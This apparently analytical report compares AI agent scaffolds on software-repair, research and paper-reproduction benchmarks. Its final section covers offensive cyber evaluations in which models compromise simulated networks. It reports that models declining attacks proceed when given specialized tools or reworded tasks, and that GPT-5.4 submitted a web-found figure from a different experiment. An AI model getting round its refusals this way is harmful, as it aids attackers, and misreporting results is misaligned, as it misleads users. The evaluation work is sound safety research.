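| Tasks | Agent | Difference in pass rate | p-value |
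|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.00 points | 0.74 |
| Computation | Codex | +2.51 points | 0.10 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.67 points | 0.47 |
| SWE-bench | Codex | +0.33 points | 0.70 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although costs varied more. The agents also tended to solve the same tasks whatever tools they had. Yang, Yu and Desell counted a task as solved if the agent passed at least two of three attempts. By that measure, the three versions of each agent had different results on only 9% of SWE-bench tasks and 1% to 3% of the computation tasks.

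The restrictions were less secure on Codex than on Claude Code. Codex has no setting that turns off its editing tool, so the researchers had to ask the model not to use it. In the runs they checked, fewer than 1% of the recorded actions broke this rule. A more important limitation for premise 2 is that even the most restricted agent kept the rest of its scaffold, including its instructions and its handling of the conversation. The experiment therefore shows that strong models can do without special tools, but it doesn't test whether they can do without the rest of the scaffold.

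*MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a model calls its tools matters when the tools are the same. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that gives the model each tool's name, description and list of inputs. The researchers used this information to generate a matching command for every tool, so that agents could do the same things from the command line. They wrote 50 office tasks set in two simulated companies. Most of the tasks took 50 to 100 tool calls.

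The older Claude Opus 4.6 did better with commands in one company and better with MCP in another. In the company with more than 30,000 records, its success rate was 8.5% with MCP and 17.7% with commands. In the company with about 2,000 records, it was 11.8% with MCP and 7.3% with commands.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each did about as well with MCP as with commands. Dividing the reported cost per run by the cost per solved task implies that Opus 4.8 succeeded in about 15% of runs with MCP and 14% with commands, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 14% and 16%. With so few successes on 50 tasks, a difference of a few points is harder to rule out than one as large as Opus 4.6's. The experiment also tested purpose-built commands, which are more convenient than a bare shell.

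### How large a difference a tie can hide

The size of the gap that a tie can hide depends on the number of tasks. Suppose two agents each solve about 75% of 500 tasks. If the results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference between their success rates is

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ ±5.4 percentage points.

If two agents' scores tied, either agent could then actually be 5 points better, which at this level is a fifth of all failures. The 4.8 points that Live-SWE-agent gained from its extra prompting would not be significant by this method.

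The method wastes information, however, because both agents attempted the same tasks. We can't learn which agent is better from a task that both solve or both fail. If the agents have equal success rates and disagree on a fraction d of n tasks, the interval is about ±1.96 × √(d/n). Two unrelated agents that each solve 75% would disagree on 37.5% of tasks, which gives the same 5.4 points as before. If they disagree on only 9%, as the versions in Yang, Yu and Desell did on SWE-bench, the interval shrinks to ±2.6 points. Single attempts would disagree somewhat more often than majority results, so the real interval would be a little wider.

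Narrowing the interval to ±2 points, the margin Gringras used to test for equality, would require about 3,600 tasks with independent samples, or about 860 with paired samples that disagree 9% of the time. None of the experiments above is that large. Yang, Yu and Desell found a difference of −1.67 points for Claude Code on SWE-bench, with a p-value of 0.47. Those two numbers imply a rough 95% interval from 6 points worse to 3 points better, so removing the usual tools could still cause a moderate loss.

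METR's 50.7% means that the estimated difference between Claude Code and the simple loop was close to zero. It doesn't show that the estimate was precise, since a test with ten tasks could have produced the same percentage. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference" to these models' time horizons.

The 2024 result had wide error bars too. Treating the 18.0% and 11.0% scores as independent samples of 300 tasks each gives an interval of about 1 to 13 points for SWE-agent's advantage. The advantage was probably real, but it may have been much smaller or larger than 7 points, so the size of its decline since then is also uncertain.

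### Why simple loops caught up

Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that good interfaces prevented. Hou and colleagues showed this by running GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and on, and classifying the errors behind each requirement it failed to meet. With reasoning off, switching from MCP to commands reduced badly formed queries from 36% to 23%. Turning reasoning on without changing the interface reduced them to 16%, and reduced errors in choosing a tool from 20% to 7%. Most of the remaining failures came from poor planning or from missing some of the relevant records, which a different interface does little to fix.

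Part of the improvement comes from training. Developers now train models on records of agents working through long tasks, which teaches them things like when to search, when to run tests and how to recover from errors. A model trained this way can use a plain loop to carry out procedures that once had to be built into the scaffold. But it may also learn habits that suit only the scaffold used to make the records.

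Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) studied this in *DCAS* with open models of about 30 billion parameters. Most public collections of training runs come from the OpenHands scaffold. The researchers tested models trained on OpenHands runs, and the models these were made from, on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
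|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training on runs | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, before training on runs | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model loses 29 points when moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego does even worse in OpenCode, scoring below the model it came from, because it writes tool calls in a format OpenCode cannot parse. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training on one scaffold created these gaps, since the original models' scores vary by fewer points.

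The table supports that conclusion less clearly for the plain loop. Before this training, Qwen3-32B loses almost three quarters of its score in mini-SWE-agent, a larger share than either trained model loses. Training on OpenHands runs then raised its score by 29.6 points in mini-SWE-agent and by only 23.6 in OpenHands itself, so what it learned carried over to a much simpler scaffold. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Similar training can therefore make a model less dependent on elaborate scaffolds or leave it dependent on one.

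The researchers think planning habits explain much of the difference. They collected 576 successful runs in which another model, working in Claude Code, wrote a plan before starting. A model trained on those runs improved in scaffolds that were not part of the training. If this result holds more widely, developers can train models to plan across different scaffolds, and a scaffold's own planning stage becomes less necessary.

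The evidence about training is less direct for the strongest models. Bloop's account of Claude Sonnet 4 and METR's remark about GPT-5-Codex both suggest that developers train models for particular tools. This could explain why Claude and GPT models score slightly higher on Terminal-Bench when they run in their makers' products. If so, an evaluator who tests such a model only in a plain loop might underestimate it by a few points.

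The plain loop may also favor some models over others. SWE-agent's developers recommend mini-SWE-agent for training models as well as testing them, and a model trained in it would have an advantage on the bash-only leaderboard.

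## Tasks where the scaffold still changes the score

In some experiments outside software repair, scores differed much more between scaffolds, even though every agent could run commands. The two most informative experiments tested agents on general research questions and on reproducing scientific results.

### General research questions

GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models on the 53 questions of Level 1 and the 86 harder questions of Level 2, with three attempts at each question. The tests used three scaffolds, all of which included a shell. The first was ReAct, the simple loop. In the second, a planner writes a short plan, an actor carries it out with the tools, and a rater checks the answer and can ask for more work. In the third, the model writes a plan without using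 tools, and then a fresh conversation carries it out.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that hit a software defect.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
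| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The scaffold changed Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points and also changed which model scored higher. GPT-5.5 beat Opus by 21 points in ReAct but lost to it by 6 with the planner, actor and rater.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs cut off by the defect, an error code from Anthropic's service. The defect ended 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs with the rater and 53 with the executor, but none in ReAct. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest, which may be too generous. Starace links the defect to runs in which the software had already trimmed old web addresses from the conversation, and those were probably long runs on hard questions. The real gap is therefore likely to be between 14 and 28 points.

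ReAct had a browser instead of a search function, and it had no text editor. Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of control flow. Opus's scores with those two differ by only 1 point. Its gain over ReAct could come from the search tool or from having a written plan, since both planning scaffolds have these. But control flow alone made a larger difference for Haiku, which scored 26 points higher with the rater, and for Gemini, which scored 11 points higher with the executor.

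Extra inference is a less likely explanation here than it was for Rodionov's results on ARC-AGI-3. Averaged over the five models at Level 2, ReAct made 22 tool calls and wrote 4,800 tokens per attempt, while the planning scaffolds made 6 to 9 calls and wrote about 3,000 tokens. When a tool call failed partway through, agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, compared with 57% with the rater and 51% with the executor.

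A more serious limitation is that Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, to control costs. A separate planning step makes the model think before it acts, which reasoning mode does anyway, so the gaps might well be smaller in normal use. Hou and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.4 gained more from reasoning than from a better interface. Also, only 5,907 of Starace's 6,255 planned runs finished, and all the missing ones belong to Claude models.

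### Reproducing published results

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues corrected errors in the benchmark and ran three models in several scaffolds on the resulting 39 tasks. Codex CLI, Claude Code and OpenCode are general coding agents, while CORE-Agent is specialized, with prompts written for this benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the reasoning setting in parentheses.

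| Model | Its maker's product | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 (medium) | 84.6 (high) | 51.3 (medium) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 (on) | 82.1 (on) | 82.1 (off) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 (adaptive) | 82.1 (off) | 100 (off) |

GPT-5.4 solved 17 fewer tasks in CORE-Agent than in Codex CLI, and it solved no task in CORE-Agent that it failed in Codex CLI. That difference is far too lopsided to be chance. Opus 4.6 solved three more tasks in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, which could easily be chance. Liu and Han (2026) calculate in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

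The scaffolds also ran under different limits. CORE-Agent had five hours and up to 200 steps per task, with one retry, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and three retries. The longer time limit probably helped Opus 4.6, but it makes GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent harder to explain.

The effect of a scaffold can depend on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. This is clearest in the two scaffolds that all three models shared. Switching from OpenCode to CORE-Agent lowered GPT-5.4's score by 33 points and raised Opus 4.6's by 18.

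One task, which asked for an accuracy figure from a program that trains a classifier, shows how the scaffold can change the score. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the paper's published results, and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 found the same kind of fault, replaced the links and solved the task. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 hit a crash caused by an overlong file path. It diagnosed the crash, changed one setting and got the right answer. Opus 4.6 made the same repair in Claude Code and computed the correct figure, but reached the 45-minute limit before it could submit.

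Nadgir and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort the 56 failures from ten such runs by cause:

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Missing or incompatible software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Gave up | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
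| Rounding or format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The columns cover different numbers of runs and different models, so the totals are not comparable, but the causes of failure clearly differ. Agents in OpenCode mostly failed because they didn't get the paper's code running in time, while those in CORE-Agent mostly failed because they submitted a wrong answer.

The scaffolds also led the same model to work differently. GPT-5.4 read answers off an image of a figure in 1% of its Codex CLI runs and 56% of its CORE-Agent runs. Reading the image worked well after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code. Across all models, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it from scratch. Task difficulty doesn't explain the gap, which was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both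 approaches. Agents chose to repair the original code 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent.

GPT-5.4 also stopped early in CORE-Agent. Its failed runs there averaged 36 messages, while the tasks it failed there but solved in Codex CLI took about 75 messages in Codex CLI. In one case, the format of its output ended the run after eight messages, before it had started the intended analysis.

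Scaffolds with equal scores can still solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but 12 of the 39 tasks were solved in only one of them. Picking the best scaffold for each task would raise the score to 100% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Part of that gain is luck, because the best of several attempts beats a single attempt even in one scaffold. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest software tasks, rerunning an unchanged agent changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as many as changing the scaffold did.

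### When specialized scaffolds beat general ones

CORE-Agent had done better against a general scaffold in earlier tests. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 2025 models on nine benchmarks and wrote a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and prompts throughout. CORE-Agent beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on the uncorrected version of CORE-Bench Hard. SWE-agent beat the generalist in 11 of 12 on a sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

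This is the clearest evidence that fitting a scaffold to a benchmark raises scores, but the specialized agents also cost more than the generalist in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On the project's public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning scored 72% in SWE-agent and cost $464, while a second entry for the same model and setting scored 40% and cost $96. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from longer runs.

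The generalist may also have been a poor general scaffold. GPT-4.1 has two leaderboard entries, at 44% and 2%, and o3 has two, at 46% and 0%. The 0% run cost $586. Both models could evidently solve many of these tasks, and the lack of a specialized editor is unlikely to reduce a score to zero. A fault in how the scaffold and the model worked together is a more plausible explanation.

Specialized scaffolds can also inflate scores by giving the model examples from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues dropped an airline customer service scaffold from their study after finding such examples in its prompts.

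By December 2025, CORE-Agent had lost its advantage for most of the Claude models the team tried. The team's announcement that month, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that before corrections to the grading, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code.

Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also did better in Claude Code, by 14 and 18 points. Only the older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, by almost 10 points.

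The announcement offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent counts against the second explanation as a general rule. The first fits GPT-5.4's results only partly, because that model still solved 84.6% of tasks in OpenCode, which OpenAI did not make. Some of the original gap may also have come from the benchmark, since Opus 4.5's disadvantage in CORE-Agent fell from 36 points to 8 on the corrected tasks.

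### How much the model matters by comparison

In broader surveys, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. Rodionov describes one, Exgentic, in which Bandel and colleagues compared five agent architectures and five models on six benchmarks without adapting the agents to each benchmark. Among closed-source models, the model explained more of the variation in scores than the architecture did, but the architecture still made a real difference for a given model.

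*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, after adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart on the raw score scale and the best and worst scaffolds were 0.087 apart, a ratio of 5.2. But the analysis estimates one effect per scaffold across all models, so a scaffold that lowers one model's score by 33 points and raises another's by 18 would appear to do little harm.

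The ratio also depends on which models are compared. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, instead found that the scaffold mattered more than the model. Moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another raised its score by 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4), while replacing a smaller or rival model with HY4 inside a fixed scaffold raised the score by only 5.1 to 6.0 points. Timeouts explain little of the scaffold's effect, which was still 8.6 points when runs that timed out were excluded. However, the models in this test were close competitors, and a survey that includes both weak and strong models will find larger differences between models.

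Liu and Han's results are closer to those for software repair. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs to measure chance variation. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger of their two sets of software tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval of about 1 point either way. They also tested one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, and again found only small differences. So the choice of scaffold doesn't always make a large difference outside software repair.

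Tools may matter more than control flow in specialized fields. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* tested agents on problems in chemistry and materials science. It made little difference whether the agents used ReAct or plain tool calling, but success depended heavily on how well the tools matched the task. This is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it may seem, because an agent with a shell might be able to write or install the missing tools.

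### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejected the prediction.

Opus is a clear exception to any simple rule, but the prediction did not fail completely. At Level 2, the gap between the best and worst scaffold averages about 17 points for the three flagship models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, compared with 24 for Haiku and Sonnet. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points, and none of the differences between its scaffolds was statistically significant. Even 6 points probably overstates the effect, since the best and worst of three scores would usually differ by chance even if the scaffolds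 were equally good.

Starace suggests two explanations for the contrast between the levels. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or the strong models' scores at Level 1 may be too high to leave room for a large gap. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the gap can reappear on a harder benchmark even if it disappears on today's.

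The same problem affects results for newer models. In Liu and Han's larger set of software tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in all three scaffolds, while the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B varied by 9 points. But Opus 5.5 failed at most 6.9% of the tasks, so a 2-point difference is more than a quarter of its failures. Their 45 hardest tasks are a better test because they leave more room for improvement. Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of them in every scaffold, which suggests that it depends little on the scaffold for this kind of work, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

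CORE-Bench shows no steady trend. Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code, and Opus 4.6 did at least as well in CORE-Agent as in Claude Code. GPT-5.4, which is stronger than most of the models in the 2025 comparisons, has the largest gap between scaffolds. Better models may need less help from a scaffold but still score worse in one that suits them badly.

### Added ability or a bad fit

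These differences may arise because a good scaffold supplies a procedure that the model would not reliably follow by itself, or because a badly fitting one misdirects the model, parses its output incorrectly or stops it too soon. Comparing each specialized scaffold with a plain loop that has the same tools and budget would help to show whether the scaffold improves the model's performance or reduces it.

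Most of the largest gaps suggest a poor fit between the scaffold and the model or benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved 17 more tasks in a general coding agent than in the scaffold designed for the benchmark, and broken links and an early exit account for some of its failures. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han also traced Qwen3.8-27B's low score in OpenCode to responses that hit the output limit, which OpenCode doesn't continue. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one, where it ran about two thirds as many commands. The update is unlikely to have removed a skill that the scaffold had been supplying to the model.

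Requiring a plan up front can also lower the score. On GAIA's Level 1 tasks, Haiku scored 46% with ReAct but 23% when it had to write the whole plan first.

The best evidence that a scaffold can add ability is Gemini's result at Level 2. Gemini scored 17 points higher with a planner and executor than in ReAct, and 11 points higher than with a planner, actor and rater that had the same tools as the planner and executor. It also had the lowest cost per correct answer of any combination in the study. Rodionov's scripted resets also suggest that scaffolds can add ability. But Starace did not test a plain loop with the same web tool, so part of Gemini's 17-point gain may come from the tool. These gains are smaller than the worst losses from a poorly fitting scaffold, and they are consistent with METR's null result, which came from other tasks and scaffolds.

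A model can score lower in the plain loop than in a specialized scaffold, which is a problem for premise 2. If specialized scaffolds could only lower scores, an evaluator could use the plain loop and lose nothing. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, over two runs of each. This was the largest gap among many comparisons, so luck probably inflated it, and on the larger set of tasks the two scaffolds were within about 3 points of each other. Opus's low score in ReAct on GAIA may be another example.

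A score from one scaffold is therefore unreliable under either reading. Someone who had tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent, where it scored 51.3%, would have concluded that it could reproduce about half of the papers and that Opus 4.6 was far ahead of it. Nadgir and colleagues discovered the mistake only by running the same model in other scaffolds, where it solved all 19 tasks it had failed.

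## Cyberattack tests and recorded misuse

Researchers have compared scaffolds on hacking more often than on any other dangerous ability, and the results resemble those for software repair. In 2025, models with only a shell failed at attacks that they could complete with a purpose-built toolkit. By late 2026, the strongest models could take over entire test networks with little more than a shell. Weaker models may still gain a lot from a good scaffold. Records of real attacks suggest that scaffolds also affect risk in ways that success rates don't measure.

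### Incalmo, with and without the toolkit

In June 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic published tests of six models on ten simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines. The models had to break into a network, move from machine to machine and copy data out. One of the networks imitated the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. The researchers ran the models with and without Incalmo, a toolkit that converts general instructions, such as "scan the network", into the right commands.

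With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four others. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied from one of them.

Incalmo made a bigger difference than any scaffold in the software comparisons, but it gave the models ready-made knowledge of how to exploit the targets' weaknesses as well as a convenient interface. The researchers had also built some of its tools with these networks in mind. The networks had no active defenses, and the attacks used only known vulnerabilities.

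Incalmo issued ordinary commands, which a model with a shell could in principle have issued itself. The result is therefore consistent with premise 1, but it shows that premise 2 was false for the models of the time. In one run without the toolkit, Sonnet 3.5 searched files on its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without looking for the network it was supposed to attack.

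Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax simulation, giving it only a shell on a Kali Linux machine. Kali is a free version of Linux that includes standard penetration-testing programs. Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in two of five trials. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes this result and attributes it to the model recognizing a publicized flaw and writing code to exploit it without looking anything up. Sonnet 3.5 had needed the toolkit to supply that knowledge.

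Two successes in five trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%. The flaw was also old and well documented, which made it easier to recall than most. Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the follow-up without the toolkit. So by January 2026, premise 2 held at best for some networks, some of the time.

### Web challenges and small targets

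Capture-the-flag challenges are smaller tests in which an attacker proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Code with three agents they had designed, using 30 of these challenges, all involving vulnerable web applications.

The simplest of the three could only run shell commands and Python programs. The second added an evaluator, a separate model call that scored each proposed action and could send it back for revision. The third also had a planner, which explored the application first and wrote a plan for the others. All three used GPT-5, while Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.5.

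| Agent | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Average cost per run | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and Python | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 5.6 minutes |
| With evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 13.3 minutes |
| With planner and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 15.4 minutes |
| Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 | 4.7 minutes |

The tie at 19 overstates how well the GPT-5 agents did relative to Claude Code, because they had three attempts at each challenge and Claude Code had one. Per attempt, the simplest GPT-5 agent solved 50% of the challenges, the most elaborate solved 59%, and Claude Code solved 63%. Claude Code also ran a different model, so its small lead could come from the model, the scaffold or chance.

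The comparison among the three GPT-5 agents is cleaner. Adding roles didn't increase the number of challenges GPT-5 could solve, but it made success more consistent. The number solved on all three attempts rose from 12 with the simplest agent to 16 with the most elaborate, though the latter's eight extra successes in 90 runs could be luck. The cost per successful run also fell, from $1.80 to about $1.00, partly because the agent with a planner tended to abandon hopeless attempts earlier, while the simplest agent often kept trying until it reached the 50-step limit.

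Changing the model made a much larger difference. With GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-5, the simplest agent solved only 9 challenges.

The failures help to separate premises 1 and 2. No agent solved any of the three challenges that required a web browser to run a page's code, because none had a browser. A scaffold with a browser might have solved them, but so might a shell agent on a machine where it could install one. Another challenge required several actions to overlap in time. The agents could have done this with a Python program, but Claude Code never worked out that the challenge called for it. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognizing the vulnerability is the main obstacle. The planner identified it correctly in 23 challenges, and the agent solved 19 of those.

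Other ways of dividing the work can lower the success rate. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five designs on 20 small vulnerable programs, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. Every run had the same tools, prompts and budget. In half of the 600 runs, the agents could read the target's source code. A run counted as a success only if a separate program confirmed that the agent had found and exploited the right flaw.

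| Design | How it works | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Lists suspected flaws and tests them in order | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Independent copies | Three single agents work separately, and the best result counts | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Voting | Three agents vote on which flaw to test first, with one fallback | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Central planner | A planner lists suspected flaws, and a specialist tests only the first | 36.7% | $0.115 |
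| Two branches | Each branch tests one suspected flaw | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The most successful design has no specialized roles. It runs the single agent three times and keeps the best result, which a short shell script could also do. If the three attempts had succeeded or failed independently, the single agent's success rate of 50.8% would have risen to about 88%. It rose only to 64.2%, which means the attempts often failed on the same targets.

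The central planner did worst, probably because a run failed if the planner's first guess was wrong, whereas the single agent could move on to its second guess. Bouchari and colleagues' planner didn't have this restriction and may have helped a little. Whether a planning stage helps depends on its design, so a test of one badly designed planner is weak evidence about planners in general.

The five designs differed by up to 27.5 points, while the three models were within 4.5 points of each other. As with DeltaScience, the spread between models was small partly because they were close competitors. The targets were only 15 to 44 lines of code each, so these results may not carry over to an attack that lasts for hours.

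### Larger networks

A scaffold could matter more in a long attack, where an agent has more chances to lose track of its findings or pursue a dead end. In a December 2025 study, Lin, Jones and colleagues compared AI agents with cybersecurity professionals in real-world penetration testing, and a specialized scaffold called ARTEMIS did better than general ones. Bouchari and colleagues, who cite the study among the reports of near-human performance that led them to run their own test, found that Claude Code tied with the engineered agents. Their result doesn't contradict the ARTEMIS study, because small web challenges require much less organization than a real network. But the ARTEMIS study is older than the strongest models of 2026, and the Incalmo follow-up shows how quickly a toolkit's advantage can shrink.

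A newer test suggests that weaker models can still gain a great deal from specialized scaffolding. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models attack a defended corporate test network. Each model controlled its own machine and issued one command at a time, with no menu of tools or additional scaffold. The firm averaged two scores, one for how far the model's attack progressed and one for how well it found flaws in compiled software. Claude Mythos came first with 80. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13, and usually got no further than initial access to the network. But when Booz Allen paired Claude Sonnet with an attack scaffold, it "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance".

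"Rivaled" is too vague to turn into a number. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says the scaffold closed a 67-point gap, which assumes that it brought Sonnet level with Mythos on both halves of the index. Sonnet 5 had scored 27 for its attacks and 0 for finding flaws, compared with 86 and 74 for Mythos. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so the firm has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks are easy.

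Part of the gain could also have come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen found that a model that refuses to attack in one setting may go ahead when it has specialized tools and workflows or a differently worded task. If that happened with Sonnet, part of the gain reflects an ability the model already had but was declining to use. This makes little difference to someone trying to stop misuse, but it matters a good deal for premise 2, which is about what models can do with a shell rather than which requests they accept.

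By October 28, Booz Allen (2026) had extended the index to 30 models and judged that three, at the top of the index, could carry out a full attack without an added scaffold. Claude Opus 5 took complete control of the test network in every attempt, with or without a stolen password.

These results suggest that scaffolds do less to raise a leading model's best performance than to increase the number of models that can match it. If an attack scaffold can bring a model from 15th place close to first, a test with a plain shell may miss many models that are nearly capable of a full attack. Some of those may be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. One open-weight model in the October index, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 70 for attacks, while the best model scored 86. Booz Allen acknowledged in its September report that it didn't know how well open-weight models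 would do with optimized scaffolds.

### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested several generations of models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, called The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

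AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first full completion of the range The Last Ones, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both ranges. In July, according to TechInformed, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Its developer, Moonshot AI, later released the model's weights.

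AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two models had beaten the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

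| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
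| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the differences between 1, 3 and 6 successes could easily be due to chance. The change on Zero Energy is much clearer, since the success rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for its successors.

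The agents on Zero Energy began on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no passwords for the company's systems. AISI gave them only an objective. It found that the agents "built or repaired their own tools", designed experiments, and combined what they learned from different systems (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. In 2025, Incalmo's developers had to supply tools and knowledge for a much easier attack. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied its own, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

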